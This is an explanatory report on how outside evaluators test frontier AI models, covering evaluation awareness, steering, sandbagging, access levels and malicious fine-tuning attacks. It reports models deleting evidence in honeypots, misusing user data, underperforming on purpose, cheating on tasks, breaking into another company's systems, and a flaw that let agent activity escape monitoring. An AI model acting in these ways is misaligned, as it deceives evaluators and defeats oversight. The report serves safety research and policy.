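The team then applied the vector to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test for deception. It classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as test-like, depending on the set. The prompts in the set with the lowest share were shorter and described more realistic situations.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a different way to bring out unspoken awareness, which compares two versions of a model. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a score, called a logit. Anthropic exaggerated the difference between the new model's logits and an older model's:

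$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{new}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{new}} - z_{\text{old}})$$

Suppose a model can only open its answer by either calling the scenario a test or starting the task, and the logit for starting the task is always 0. If the logit for calling it a test is −1 in the old model and 1 in the new one, the old model calls it a test 27% of the time and the new model 73%. With $\alpha = 1$, that logit becomes 3 and the rate rises to 95%.

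Amplifying Sonnet 4.5 in this way made it mention testing more often and earlier, including in a scenario where the ordinary model hadn't mentioned it. The method needs no access to activations. But the amplified model isn't the one Anthropic released. It was also blunter with users, so amplification exaggerates whatever training changed.

Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview with an activation verbaliser, a tool that turns activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. It took transcripts of automated behavioural audits, in which another model stages situations that might tempt the target to misbehave, and removed any whose set-up mentioned evaluation or monitoring. It then ran the verbaliser on the rest. Of the turns in these transcripts, 83.0% contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some awareness.

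In most of that last group, the model never mentioned a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) puts unverbalised awareness at 6.5% and verbalised awareness at 0.8%. (These don't quite add up to 7.6%, possibly because Anthropic counted turns with both signs separately.) An evaluator who read only the model's answers and reasoning would therefore have missed most of the awareness that the verbaliser detected.

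Anthropic also ran the verbaliser on about 2,700 turns of coding work by its own staff, and it flagged only seven, or 0.3%. That suggests few false alarms in routine use, though Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes. Results from a second tool, a vector like the one used on Llama, agreed only weakly with the verbaliser's. At least one of the two must be noisy, so the 6.5% is a rough figure.

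### Steering Sonnet 4.5

A reading of this kind shows that the information is present, but not whether it affects the model's behavior. To find out, Anthropic subtracted vectors related to testing from Sonnet 4.5's activations at every token position and reran the scenarios.

It tested 14 vectors. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into thousands of features, many of which each respond to a single recognisable concept. The features chosen had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four vectors came from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario".

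The scenarios were honeypots, staged situations in which the model has a chance to do something wrong, apparently unobserved. In one, a model that had leaked company material to students learned that a compliance scan was coming and that a maintenance window would let it delete the evidence unrecorded. The table shows the results, with those of the older Claude Sonnet 4 where Anthropic gives them:

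| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentioned testing | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective vector | Sonnet 4, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

On the honeypots, every vector reduced how often the model mentioned testing, but most raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or didn't raise it. An increase of 1% is a single prompt, so each small effect is weak evidence on its own. The 8–9% rate is harder to dismiss because Anthropic also steered with ten random features at the same strength, and none produced any misaligned actions.

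That control fits the ten feature vectors better than the four vectors from prompt pairs. Anthropic set all the feature vectors to a standard length but let the lengths of the other four vary, so one of those four could have had a larger effect partly because it was longer.

An earlier training snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly, and with some vectors it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that evaluation awareness probably accounts for some of the improvement during training, but that the model also became better behaved in ways that don't depend on it.

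Anthropic repeated the steering in 50 automated multi-turn audits. Two vectors increased several kinds of concerning behaviour clearly more than random features did. The steered model mostly went along with harmful instructions and leading scenarios, and didn't pursue harmful goals of its own. None of the vectors made it behave worse than Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1 did without steering. Based on this work, Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing frontier models before release.

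### What Anthropic found in later models

Anthropic used the same general method on Opus 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview. In both models, suppressing awareness of being tested modestly increased some forms of misaligned behaviour.

The Mythos Preview experiment had better controls. Anthropic used matched prompts to build three vectors, which represented recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The random vectors also came from matched pairs of sentences, but on irrelevant subjects, such as a train arriving at or leaving a station. Anthropic applied all the vectors at a strength of 0.1, where 1 is the average size of an activation in the model's middle layer. It found that this was about the highest strength it could use without producing garbled or odd answers.

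Steering against the three vectors made Mythos Preview mention testing less often and misbehave moderately more, though still less than Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 did without steering. The largest increase was in helping users with harmful requests. Average deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. If the model was hiding a strong tendency to deceive, this experiment didn't reveal it. For the later Opus 4.7, Anthropic reported a somewhat larger effect on deception and important omissions, but still called it modest.

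More recent reports show evaluation awareness rising, but don't always show how it affects behaviour. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored how far a real choice had been shaped by the model internally treating the situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts reached the threshold, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

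That objection seems right. A model that declines to delete evidence partly because it suspects a test can count towards the 43% whether or not it would have declined anyway. Steering is an imperfect attempt to tell those two cases apart. Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have steering tools equivalent to the developers' own.

OpenAI relies more on what the model writes in its chain of thought. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded, and warns readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against the findings on evaluation awareness. But OpenAI also found that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. A low count of verbalized metagaming is therefore less reassuring for Astra than it would have been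 for Sol.

### Does steering uncover the misbehaviour or cause it?

Tests with random vectors show that disturbing a model doesn't fully explain the extra misbehaviour, but the chosen vector may represent more than awareness of tests. If it also contains part of what makes the model behave ethically, subtracting it would cause misbehaviour directly. Anthropic accepts that it can't rule this out for Sonnet 4.5, but thinks it unlikely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct. This argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, because one vector came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when no one is watching, which is partly a description of bad conduct.

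Steering may also impair the model's judgement. In the honeypot with the compliance scan, the steered Sonnet 4.5 worked through its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic suggests that steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. That explanation fits poorly with an audit about training a content filter, where the steered model clearly noticed the problem. It wrote that it was violating the data policy by using real users' data, but used the data anyway to improve its score.

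Anthropic took 1,000 unsteered answers from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 and excluded those that mentioned testing. In the remaining answers, the activity of four test-related features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. So the features probably play a small part in the model's ordinary behaviour.

Steering can also miss misbehaviour, because it may only partly suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested. In the earlier example, with a real misbehaviour rate of 10%, steering that cut the model's recognition of tests from 90% to 50% would raise the observed rate from 1% to 5%, still half the real rate. The evaluator couldn't correct for this without knowing how often the model still recognised the test. A fall in how often the model mentions testing isn't a good guide, since steering might stop it from mentioning the test without changing whether it recognises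 it.

The best way to check whether white-box tests can expose a model that behaves differently when tested is to try them on one trained to do so. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025), which followed Tim Hua's work with such models, describes a model trained to add type hints (optional labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests and leave them out in deployment. A particular cue in the prompt always indicated a test. Steering made the model write code as it would in deployment even when the cue was present.

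That experiment is convincing partly because the researchers computed the steering vector from the model before they taught it the habit, so the vector couldn't have contained the habit. Leaving out type hints also isn't misconduct, so a general push towards bad behaviour wouldn't explain the result. Still, the researchers had planted a simple habit with a clear cue, and a frontier model's awareness of being tested may be spread across many internal signals.

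Evaluators could add an easy control to experiments on real models by applying the same vector to conversations the model already treats as real. The model has little awareness of being tested in those conversations, so removing it should hardly change its behaviour. If misbehaviour rises there too, the vector is probably causing it.

Even if a model does behave better because it recognises a test, it may not be scheming. Anthropic points out that this recognition might remind the model of its ethical principles. The practical worry is much the same, because the reminder would be missing in real use.

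### Editing the reasoning instead

Apollo Research and OpenAI tested how awareness of being evaluated affects o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They edited its written chain of thought but not its activations or weights. When they removed reasoning about being evaluated, the rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The starting rates differ, presumably because the two tests began with different transcripts.

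The change in both directions is good evidence that the written reasoning affected o3's behaviour. If editing alone had disrupted the model, covert actions would probably have changed in the same direction in both tests. The edits are also easier to inspect than steering, because anyone can read exactly what changed.

Editing a model's written reasoning can't change awareness of being tested that the model never writes down, and most of Mythos Preview's awareness was unwritten. The method also needs access that ordinary users don't have, because the tester must be able to rewrite the reasoning and let the model continue from there. That is more than black-box access but much less than access to the weights.

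### Models built to hide an ability

If evaluators suspect that a model has a hidden ability, they can also train it to do the task. This doesn't work for measuring how a model tends to behave, because the training would change that tendency.

In a few cases, models have underperformed without a direct instruction to do so. O'Brien describes a test in which o3 found a note saying that developers would delete models that scored highly in chemistry. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deliberately underperformed to avoid losing capabilities it needed for a long-term goal. In both cases the testers had given the model a reason to fail, so the results show that models can underperform on purpose but don't measure how often they do.

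*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of recovering a hidden ability from models trained to perform well when the prompt contains a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it doesn't. The score with the password shows the full ability, and an evaluator without the password tries to match it. If a model scores 25% without the password and 65% with it, a method that reaches 61% has recovered 36 of the 40 hidden points, or 90%.

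Fine-tuning on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability. Training on one hidden skill also unlocked others, even some locked with different passwords, so the examples probably didn't teach the skills from scratch. When the researchers had no examples and could only grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked too, but less reliably. That lower reliability could become a problem for abilities beyond those of human experts, because no one could write good examples.

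In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary password-locked models and others built with circuit breaking, the defence that disrupts activations. The circuit breaking was meant to make hidden abilities harder to recover. Prompting worked on both kinds for multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on the circuit-broken models for a coding task. Steering failed on the multiple-choice questions, though reference-grafting, the later steering method, matched fine-tuning on password-locked models. Combining methods helped, and the team recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can use it.

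### Detecting sandbagging

The researchers in the password experiments knew that every model was hiding something, but a real evaluator has to work out which models are. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), led by AISI, a red team prepared five models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions, and a blue team tried to identify which ones did.

The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model convincingly. Linear probes, a white-box method that checks a model's activations for a particular direction, did better, but other behaviours that the red team had trained into the models could distort their results.

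Training worked much better at recovering the ability. A single correct demonstration restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

False alarms may not matter much for a decision about release. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be can use its score after training, whether the model was hiding its ability or had not been trained enough on the task. AISI and its partners therefore recommend that developers train models on the relevant tasks before measuring what they can do. A false alarm matters far more if the evaluator plans to report that the model was deceiving its testers.

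## What access do evaluators need, and what are the risks of giving it?

Outside evaluators can train a model before testing it only if the developer lets them. They don't need a copy of the weights, because the developer's machines can run fine-tuning, steering and most other internal attacks and return the results. Developers have usually let outsiders send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's raw reasoning, but have rarely allowed much more.

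### The early case against black-box audits

Outside audits of leading closed models had mostly been black-box when Casper and colleagues argued for deeper access in 2024. One of their objections to black-box audits is that a developer who knows the auditor's test questions can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. They also argue for access to documentation, training data and the developer's own test results, which they call "outside-the-box" access.

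Some developers disagreed, including Google, which claimed while lobbying the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google's claim also has little bearing on attacks on model internals, which need a model's activations and weights more than its source code.

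Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should get more access when the situation calls for more scrutiny, but they don't think every audit has to be white-box. They also conclude that auditors should always disclose how much access they had. Without that disclosure, a reader can't tell whether an audit that found nothing was thorough.

### Model access, information and time

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes this general argument concrete by defining three levels of access, each of which includes everything in the one before it.

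| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Prompts and answers, earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, raw reasoning, filters switched on or off | Token probabilities, sampling settings, the filters' verdicts, fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Activations, gradients, fine-tuning with the evaluator's own training objective, direct access to the filters |
| Information | Topics included in and excluded from training, the system prompt, the safeguards and how well they perform | Detailed methods of the developer's own tests, settings used when the model runs | Detailed contents of the training data, full internal test reports, safety training data |
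| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

They think leading companies could offer AL2 today, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards could probably deal with any that remain. AL3 is more experimental. They write that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluators had piloted white-box access on a closed model. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) says that many evaluators do receive weights for work such as steering, but that they tend to have close ties to the developer, for example as employees.

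Time is often the tightest limit. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. That may be enough for a set of prepared prompts, but internal attacks often fail until the evaluator finds the right settings. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials of each attack on each model. Murphy and colleagues needed 1.5 to 4 hours to fine-tune a closed model. At that speed, 40 trials of one attack, run one after another, would take 60 to 160 hours, and nine attacks would take three to nine weeks. A developer could shorten this by letting evaluators run many trials at once.

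Information about a model can change what evaluators conclude from an attack. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's score on hazardous biology. An evaluator who knows which biology the developer left out of the training data can better judge whether the model already had the knowledge or learned it during fine-tuning. But Charnock and colleagues point out that extra information is of little use to evaluators who don't have time to study it.

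### The least access each test needs

The next table combines these levels with the list of techniques that Casper and colleagues matched to kinds of access.

| Test | What the evaluator must be able to do | Lowest level |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written or automated jailbreaks | Send prompts and read answers | AL1 |
| Measuring ability without refusals | Query a helpful-only version | AL1 |
| Prompt search guided by token probabilities | Read token probabilities | AL2 |
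| Fine-tuning attack, or training to recover a hidden ability | Submit training examples and query the trained copy | AL2 |
| Looking for unspoken awareness of a test | Read activations | AL3 |
| Prompt search guided by gradients | Obtain gradients | AL3 |
| Steering and refusal ablation | Read activations and change them while the model runs | AL3 |
| Embedding and latent perturbations | Obtain gradients and change embeddings or activations | AL3 |
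| Pruning | Set chosen weights to zero in a copy | AL3 |

Weight editing doesn't need its own row because ablating a direction throughout the model as it runs has the same effect. Neither paper's list includes prefilling or editing a model's written reasoning. Both require only permission to write part of the model's output, which a developer could grant without exposing any internals.

Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a technique that grey-box access doesn't allow, while Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and put it in AL2. Whether evaluators are allowed to fine-tune matters more than how it is classified, because fine-tuning has been among the strongest internal attacks in most comparisons so far. An evaluator could run it without seeing any activations.

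Even the small step from AL1 to token probabilities can save a lot of work. Suppose a model starts its answer to a harmful request with a compliant word once in 1,000 tries. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, while one who can read the probabilities for the first word sees the 0.1% in a single query.

### Running an attack on the developer's machines

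Casper and colleagues call it "de facto white-box access" when auditors can run any process on a model but can't copy its weights. In their list of techniques, full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the weights.

To test steering this way, an evaluator could upload two contrasting sets of prompts and choose a layer and a strength. The developer's server would calculate the difference-of-means vector, apply it while the model answered the test requests, and return the answers. For a fine-tuning attack, the evaluator would upload training examples and settings. The server would train a copy of the model, let the evaluator question it, and delete the copy afterward. The evaluator wouldn't receive weights or activations in either case.

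Some tests need the interface to return more than text, and those numbers can give away trade secrets. If $h$ is the model's final activation and the rows of a matrix $U$ are the vectors it uses to score each possible next token, the full list of scores is

$$z = Uh$$

Suppose $h$ holds only two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and the three tokens in the vocabulary have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The scores are $a$, $b$ and $a + b$. The third score is the sum of the other two for every prompt, so anyone who collects a few lists of scores can work out that $h$ holds two numbers. The same reasoning applies to a model with 100,000 tokens and an activation of several thousand numbers. Charnock and colleagues cite work that used returned probabilities to recover this kind of architectural detail. They warn that activations and gradients would make reverse engineering even easier and might expose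 some of the weights. A developer can reduce the risk by returning only what a test needs.

This kind of interface protects the developer better than it protects the evaluator, who has to trust that the server ran the requested attack on the right model. The evaluator can run some checks, such as comparing the output of an unsteered run with the public model's, or steering with a random vector, which should have little effect. These checks would catch careless mistakes more reliably than deliberate deception.

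The evaluator could also work at the developer's offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that this suits grey-box and white-box work because the developer doesn't have to send login credentials over the internet to an organisation whose security may be weaker. Company-managed devices and secure rooms also make it harder to take confidential material away. In US patent litigation, experts similarly read an opponent's source code on secured computers, can't remove copies and have every inspection logged. On-site evaluators still depend on the developer for their tools, and they may see or overhear things unrelated to the test.

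### Secure enclaves and the double-blind pilot

The third design, a secure enclave, is meant to protect both the developer and the evaluator. An enclave is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't read. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that never leaves the hardware. It also produces a fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches the software they agreed to. If it does, the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the test. After both approve the code, the enclave runs it and releases only the agreed results.

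The code that runs a model may itself be a trade secret, so one side may not want to show it to the other. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code, as long as the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that Google DeepMind had tried such a system on a Gemini Flash Lite model. Its partners included the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute. AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, from a reserve that the benchmarking group MLCommons kept for its AILuminate safety test, and AVERI's staff graded the answers. The system hid the prompts from Google and the weights from the evaluators.

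The pilot didn't include attacks on model internals. Trask and colleagues' technical report describes prompts going in and answers or scores coming out, with no access to activations, gradients or fine-tuning. The pilot kept the questions in a black-box test secret, which addresses Casper and colleagues' worry about developers knowing them in advance.

Its guarantees were also weaker than those of the full design. The team decided that removing Google's proprietary code would take too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect or restrict everything that ran inside the enclave. AVERI knowingly accepted this limit. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the report of what was running. Google therefore supplied the model, the cloud and part of the proof that the cloud was working properly. A neutral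 cloud provider would make that proof more convincing.

Model size is another obstacle. The pilot used a single H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so holding it would require at least 25 of those chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend the method to clusters. They report that computing speed is no longer the main difficulty, and that legal agreements and code review take more effort. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial took place as recently as 2024, when Anthropic and AISI tested the nonprofit's software on GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download.

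An enclave could in principle run a steering or fine-tuning attack and release only the results. But the secrecy that protects an evaluator's prompts would also stop the developer from seeing what the evaluator did with a model whose safeguards were off. For dangerous tests, the developer and evaluator would have to decide how much privacy to give up in return for logs that could reveal misuse.

### What METR received for GPT-5.6 Sol

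METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, has published its terms for testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final model and a "railfree" version, along with Sol's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its coding software for outside testers and answers to a questionnaire about risk. This model access corresponds to parts of AL1.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR understood that the review was a check for confidential information, and says it changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could still legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

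### How far can a helpful-only model replace an internal attack?

A helpful-only model is often the better tool for measuring what a model could do if it never refused. The evaluator doesn't have to search for a steering strength that removes refusals without damaging the model, or worry that harmful training examples taught the model the answers. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning beat the best prompts in eight of nine cases, and the exception was their helpful-only model. This suggests that an attack can add little to such a model, at least on willingness to comply.

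A model that never had the released model's safeguards can't show how hard those safeguards are to remove, which is one of the main things an evaluator needs to know about an open-weight model. It also can't show whether steering or fine-tuning results predict undiscovered jailbreaks of the released model.

Removing refusals also does not rule out sandbagging. Evaluators who suspect it need to fine-tune the model, and they could reasonably ask to fine-tune the helpful-only version. If the developer used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge before making that version, evaluators still have to find out whether further training would bring the knowledge back.

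The evaluator also needs to know how the developer made the helpful-only version and how closely it matches the commercial version, because a model without refusal training may differ in other ways. Descriptions of these models can be vague. For example, METR uses the term "railfree" without explaining whether it means a model without refusal training, a model without outside filters, or both.

### Evaluators inside the company

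METR also carried out the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one flaw the staff member found. Changing a single setting made the monitoring system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought the flaw would have been very hard to notice without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

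In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved. Embedded evaluators can therefore have less access to a model than an ordinary customer, even while they learn a great deal about the company. White-box access is separate from working on site, and a developer can also grant it to remote evaluators.

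The companies then promised much more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly committed the company to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised employee-level access on 12 September. More than 100 researchers and others soon signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which asks companies to choose independent evaluators from several organisations, let them report openly and protect them from retaliation. It also asks companies to give evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees, meaning the same systems, data and tools that senior staff use for comparable risk assessments.

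That condition would cover attacks on model internals if a company's own staff use them. For example, Anthropic's researchers steer models to suppress awareness of being tested, so an outside evaluator doing the same work at Anthropic should be able to steer them too. Apollo Research had already asked for this kind of equal access in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access*.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, the interpretability company Goodfire, and the nonprofit research lab Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six staff working inside OpenAI for four months, under "scoped rules of access", to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment. Their work covers training, evaluations and internal use.

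Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, that lets Transluce staff use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw reasoning, selected internal evaluations, many past transcripts and documents from OpenAI's safety cases, and can run some of their own tools and tests. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. OpenAI can ask for redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, although an OpenAI board committee will receive the full report.

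Activations, gradients and fine-tuning don't appear in the terms. Transluce may bring its own tools, which might use some of these if OpenAI allowed it, but it isn't established that Transluce or the other three partners have that access. Goodfire is the most likely to need activations, since it studies why models behave as they do, but this is an inference from its business, not a known term of its agreement. The November agreements are therefore good evidence that outsiders are learning more about OpenAI's safety work, but very weak evidence that they can attack its models' internals.

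Transluce itself says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but agrees that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's pledge. This criticism seems fair, though Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with broader and deeper access in early 2027.

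Evaluators' independence is also a concern. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire. An evaluator that might one day sell itself to OpenAI has a reason to stay on good terms with it, though this doesn't show that Goodfire's findings will be biased. The Forum's signatories wanted evaluators to have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

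### What developers risk

The risk of theft is a strong reason not to send a model's weights to every evaluator, but a much weaker reason to refuse a fine-tuning or steering interface, as long as the developer limits what the interface returns.

Trade secrets are harder to protect. An evaluator who works with several companies may unintentionally carry ideas between them, and one working in a company's office will learn more than one who only sends prompts. Charnock and colleagues suggest restricting each evaluator to the systems the assessment requires, supervising the work, and barring evaluators from joining a competitor for a period afterwards. They argue that with strong enough limits, an evaluator could pose less risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor immediately.

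Misuse can happen without white-box access. A malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack, and a leak of successful attacks or training data could help other people remove safeguards. Accidents are also possible. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which its models' activity went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber tests. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were set up and controlled, combined with the models' growing abilities. Better isolating the test environment would address this risk more directly than withholding activations.

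Evaluations also take up staff time. The developer has to vet people, set up devices, build interfaces and answer questions, often just before a release. Standard contracts and a single point of contact would help, but the work can still grow unexpectedly. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days on site at OpenAI, and their AI-assisted analysis of the incident cost about $400,000 in API credits.

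Developers also face a legal risk. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach, and a court could demand an AI evaluator's findings in the same way. While assessments remain voluntary, developers can avoid this risk by refusing them. Charnock and colleagues think developers will have to accept much of this risk, since an assessment that could never embarrass anyone wouldn't provide much assurance.

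A developer could accept all these drawbacks and still get an inconclusive result. METR tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a person. It had a version of Sol without guardrails and the model's raw reasoning, but Sol cheated so often that the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't consider either figure robust, and access to gradients wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

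Internal attacks leave even more to the evaluator's judgement. Chen and colleagues found that, with the same access, a hardened model can look safe under a poor steering method and break under a better one. An evaluator who has every permission in AL3 but tries only one vector at one layer learns very little if the attack fails. Readers need to know which attacks evaluators ran, how many settings they tried for each, and what the developer refused to allow. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked OpenAI for, what OpenAI declined, and how that affected its conclusions.

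## What should evaluation standards require of open and closed models?

Standards should require internal attacks on any highly capable model before its developer releases the weights, because people will tamper with the model and the developer can't recall it. For closed models, the requirement should depend on what customers can change and how likely someone is to steal the weights. Few current rules require internal attacks, although OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025.

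### How OpenAI attacked gpt-oss before releasing it

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI used a method called malicious fine-tuning to make its open-weight model, gpt-oss, as dangerous as it could before release. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had skilled staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a similar model from scratch.

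The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to repeat what scores well. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in two dangerous fields, using expert questions and a web browser for biology and 264 capture-the-flag challenges for hacking. In these challenges, the solver has to break into a practice system and find hidden text. The team kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

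They compared the results with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time. They used a helpful-only version of o3 for biology and the ordinary version for hacking, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

Before the attack, gpt-oss refused to answer a set of questions about creating biological threats, so it scored zero. After the attack, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%, but it still couldn't match experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse than o3 on the others. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests, on which the attacked model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

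The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every model scored 0% on five simulated networks unless the team gave it hints. The original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. The team estimated it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

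OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below the "High" level in its risk framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The attacked version of gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 overall, so Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

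The safeguards had failed almost completely, but OpenAI released the model because it wasn't capable enough to be very dangerous without them. Other standards for open-weight models should also require an assessment of how dangerous a model is without its safeguards. Nearly every hardened model has failed against at least one attack on its internals, so a rule that only required refusals to survive would fail almost every open model without distinguishing the harmless ones from the dangerous ones.

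Like the result of a search over prompts, this result is a lower bound, because a better attacker might get more out of the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small training sets and basic tools, and didn't try further pre-training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also testing a model it wanted to release, although METR and SecureBio gave feedback.

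The experiment also shows why evaluators shouldn't accept a description of a safeguard as evidence that it works. OpenAI had roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pre-training data, but this had no substantial effect on its biology scores compared with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. The much stricter filter used by O'Brien and colleagues did work.

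### What other developers disclose

Neither of Meta's papers on Llama 2 (2023) and Llama 3 (2024) describes anything like malicious fine-tuning. For Llama 2, more than 350 people red-teamed the model, and human raters judged its answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts. Wallace and colleagues criticise the Llama 3 paper for measuring how often the released model refused, but they leave out Meta's studies of whether volunteers did better at hacking, or at planning chemical and biological attacks, with the model than with the internet alone. Qi and colleagues' ten-example fine-tuning attack on a Llama 2 model showed how much such tests could miss.

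Refusal rates are still prominent in 2026. When the French company Mistral announced the weights of Mistral Large 4 in October, it reported an average refusal rate of 96.6% on malicious hacking requests from three public benchmarks, the highest it had measured for an open model. That rate is useful to a business that plans to run the model unchanged, but it is almost no evidence of how a tampered copy would behave.

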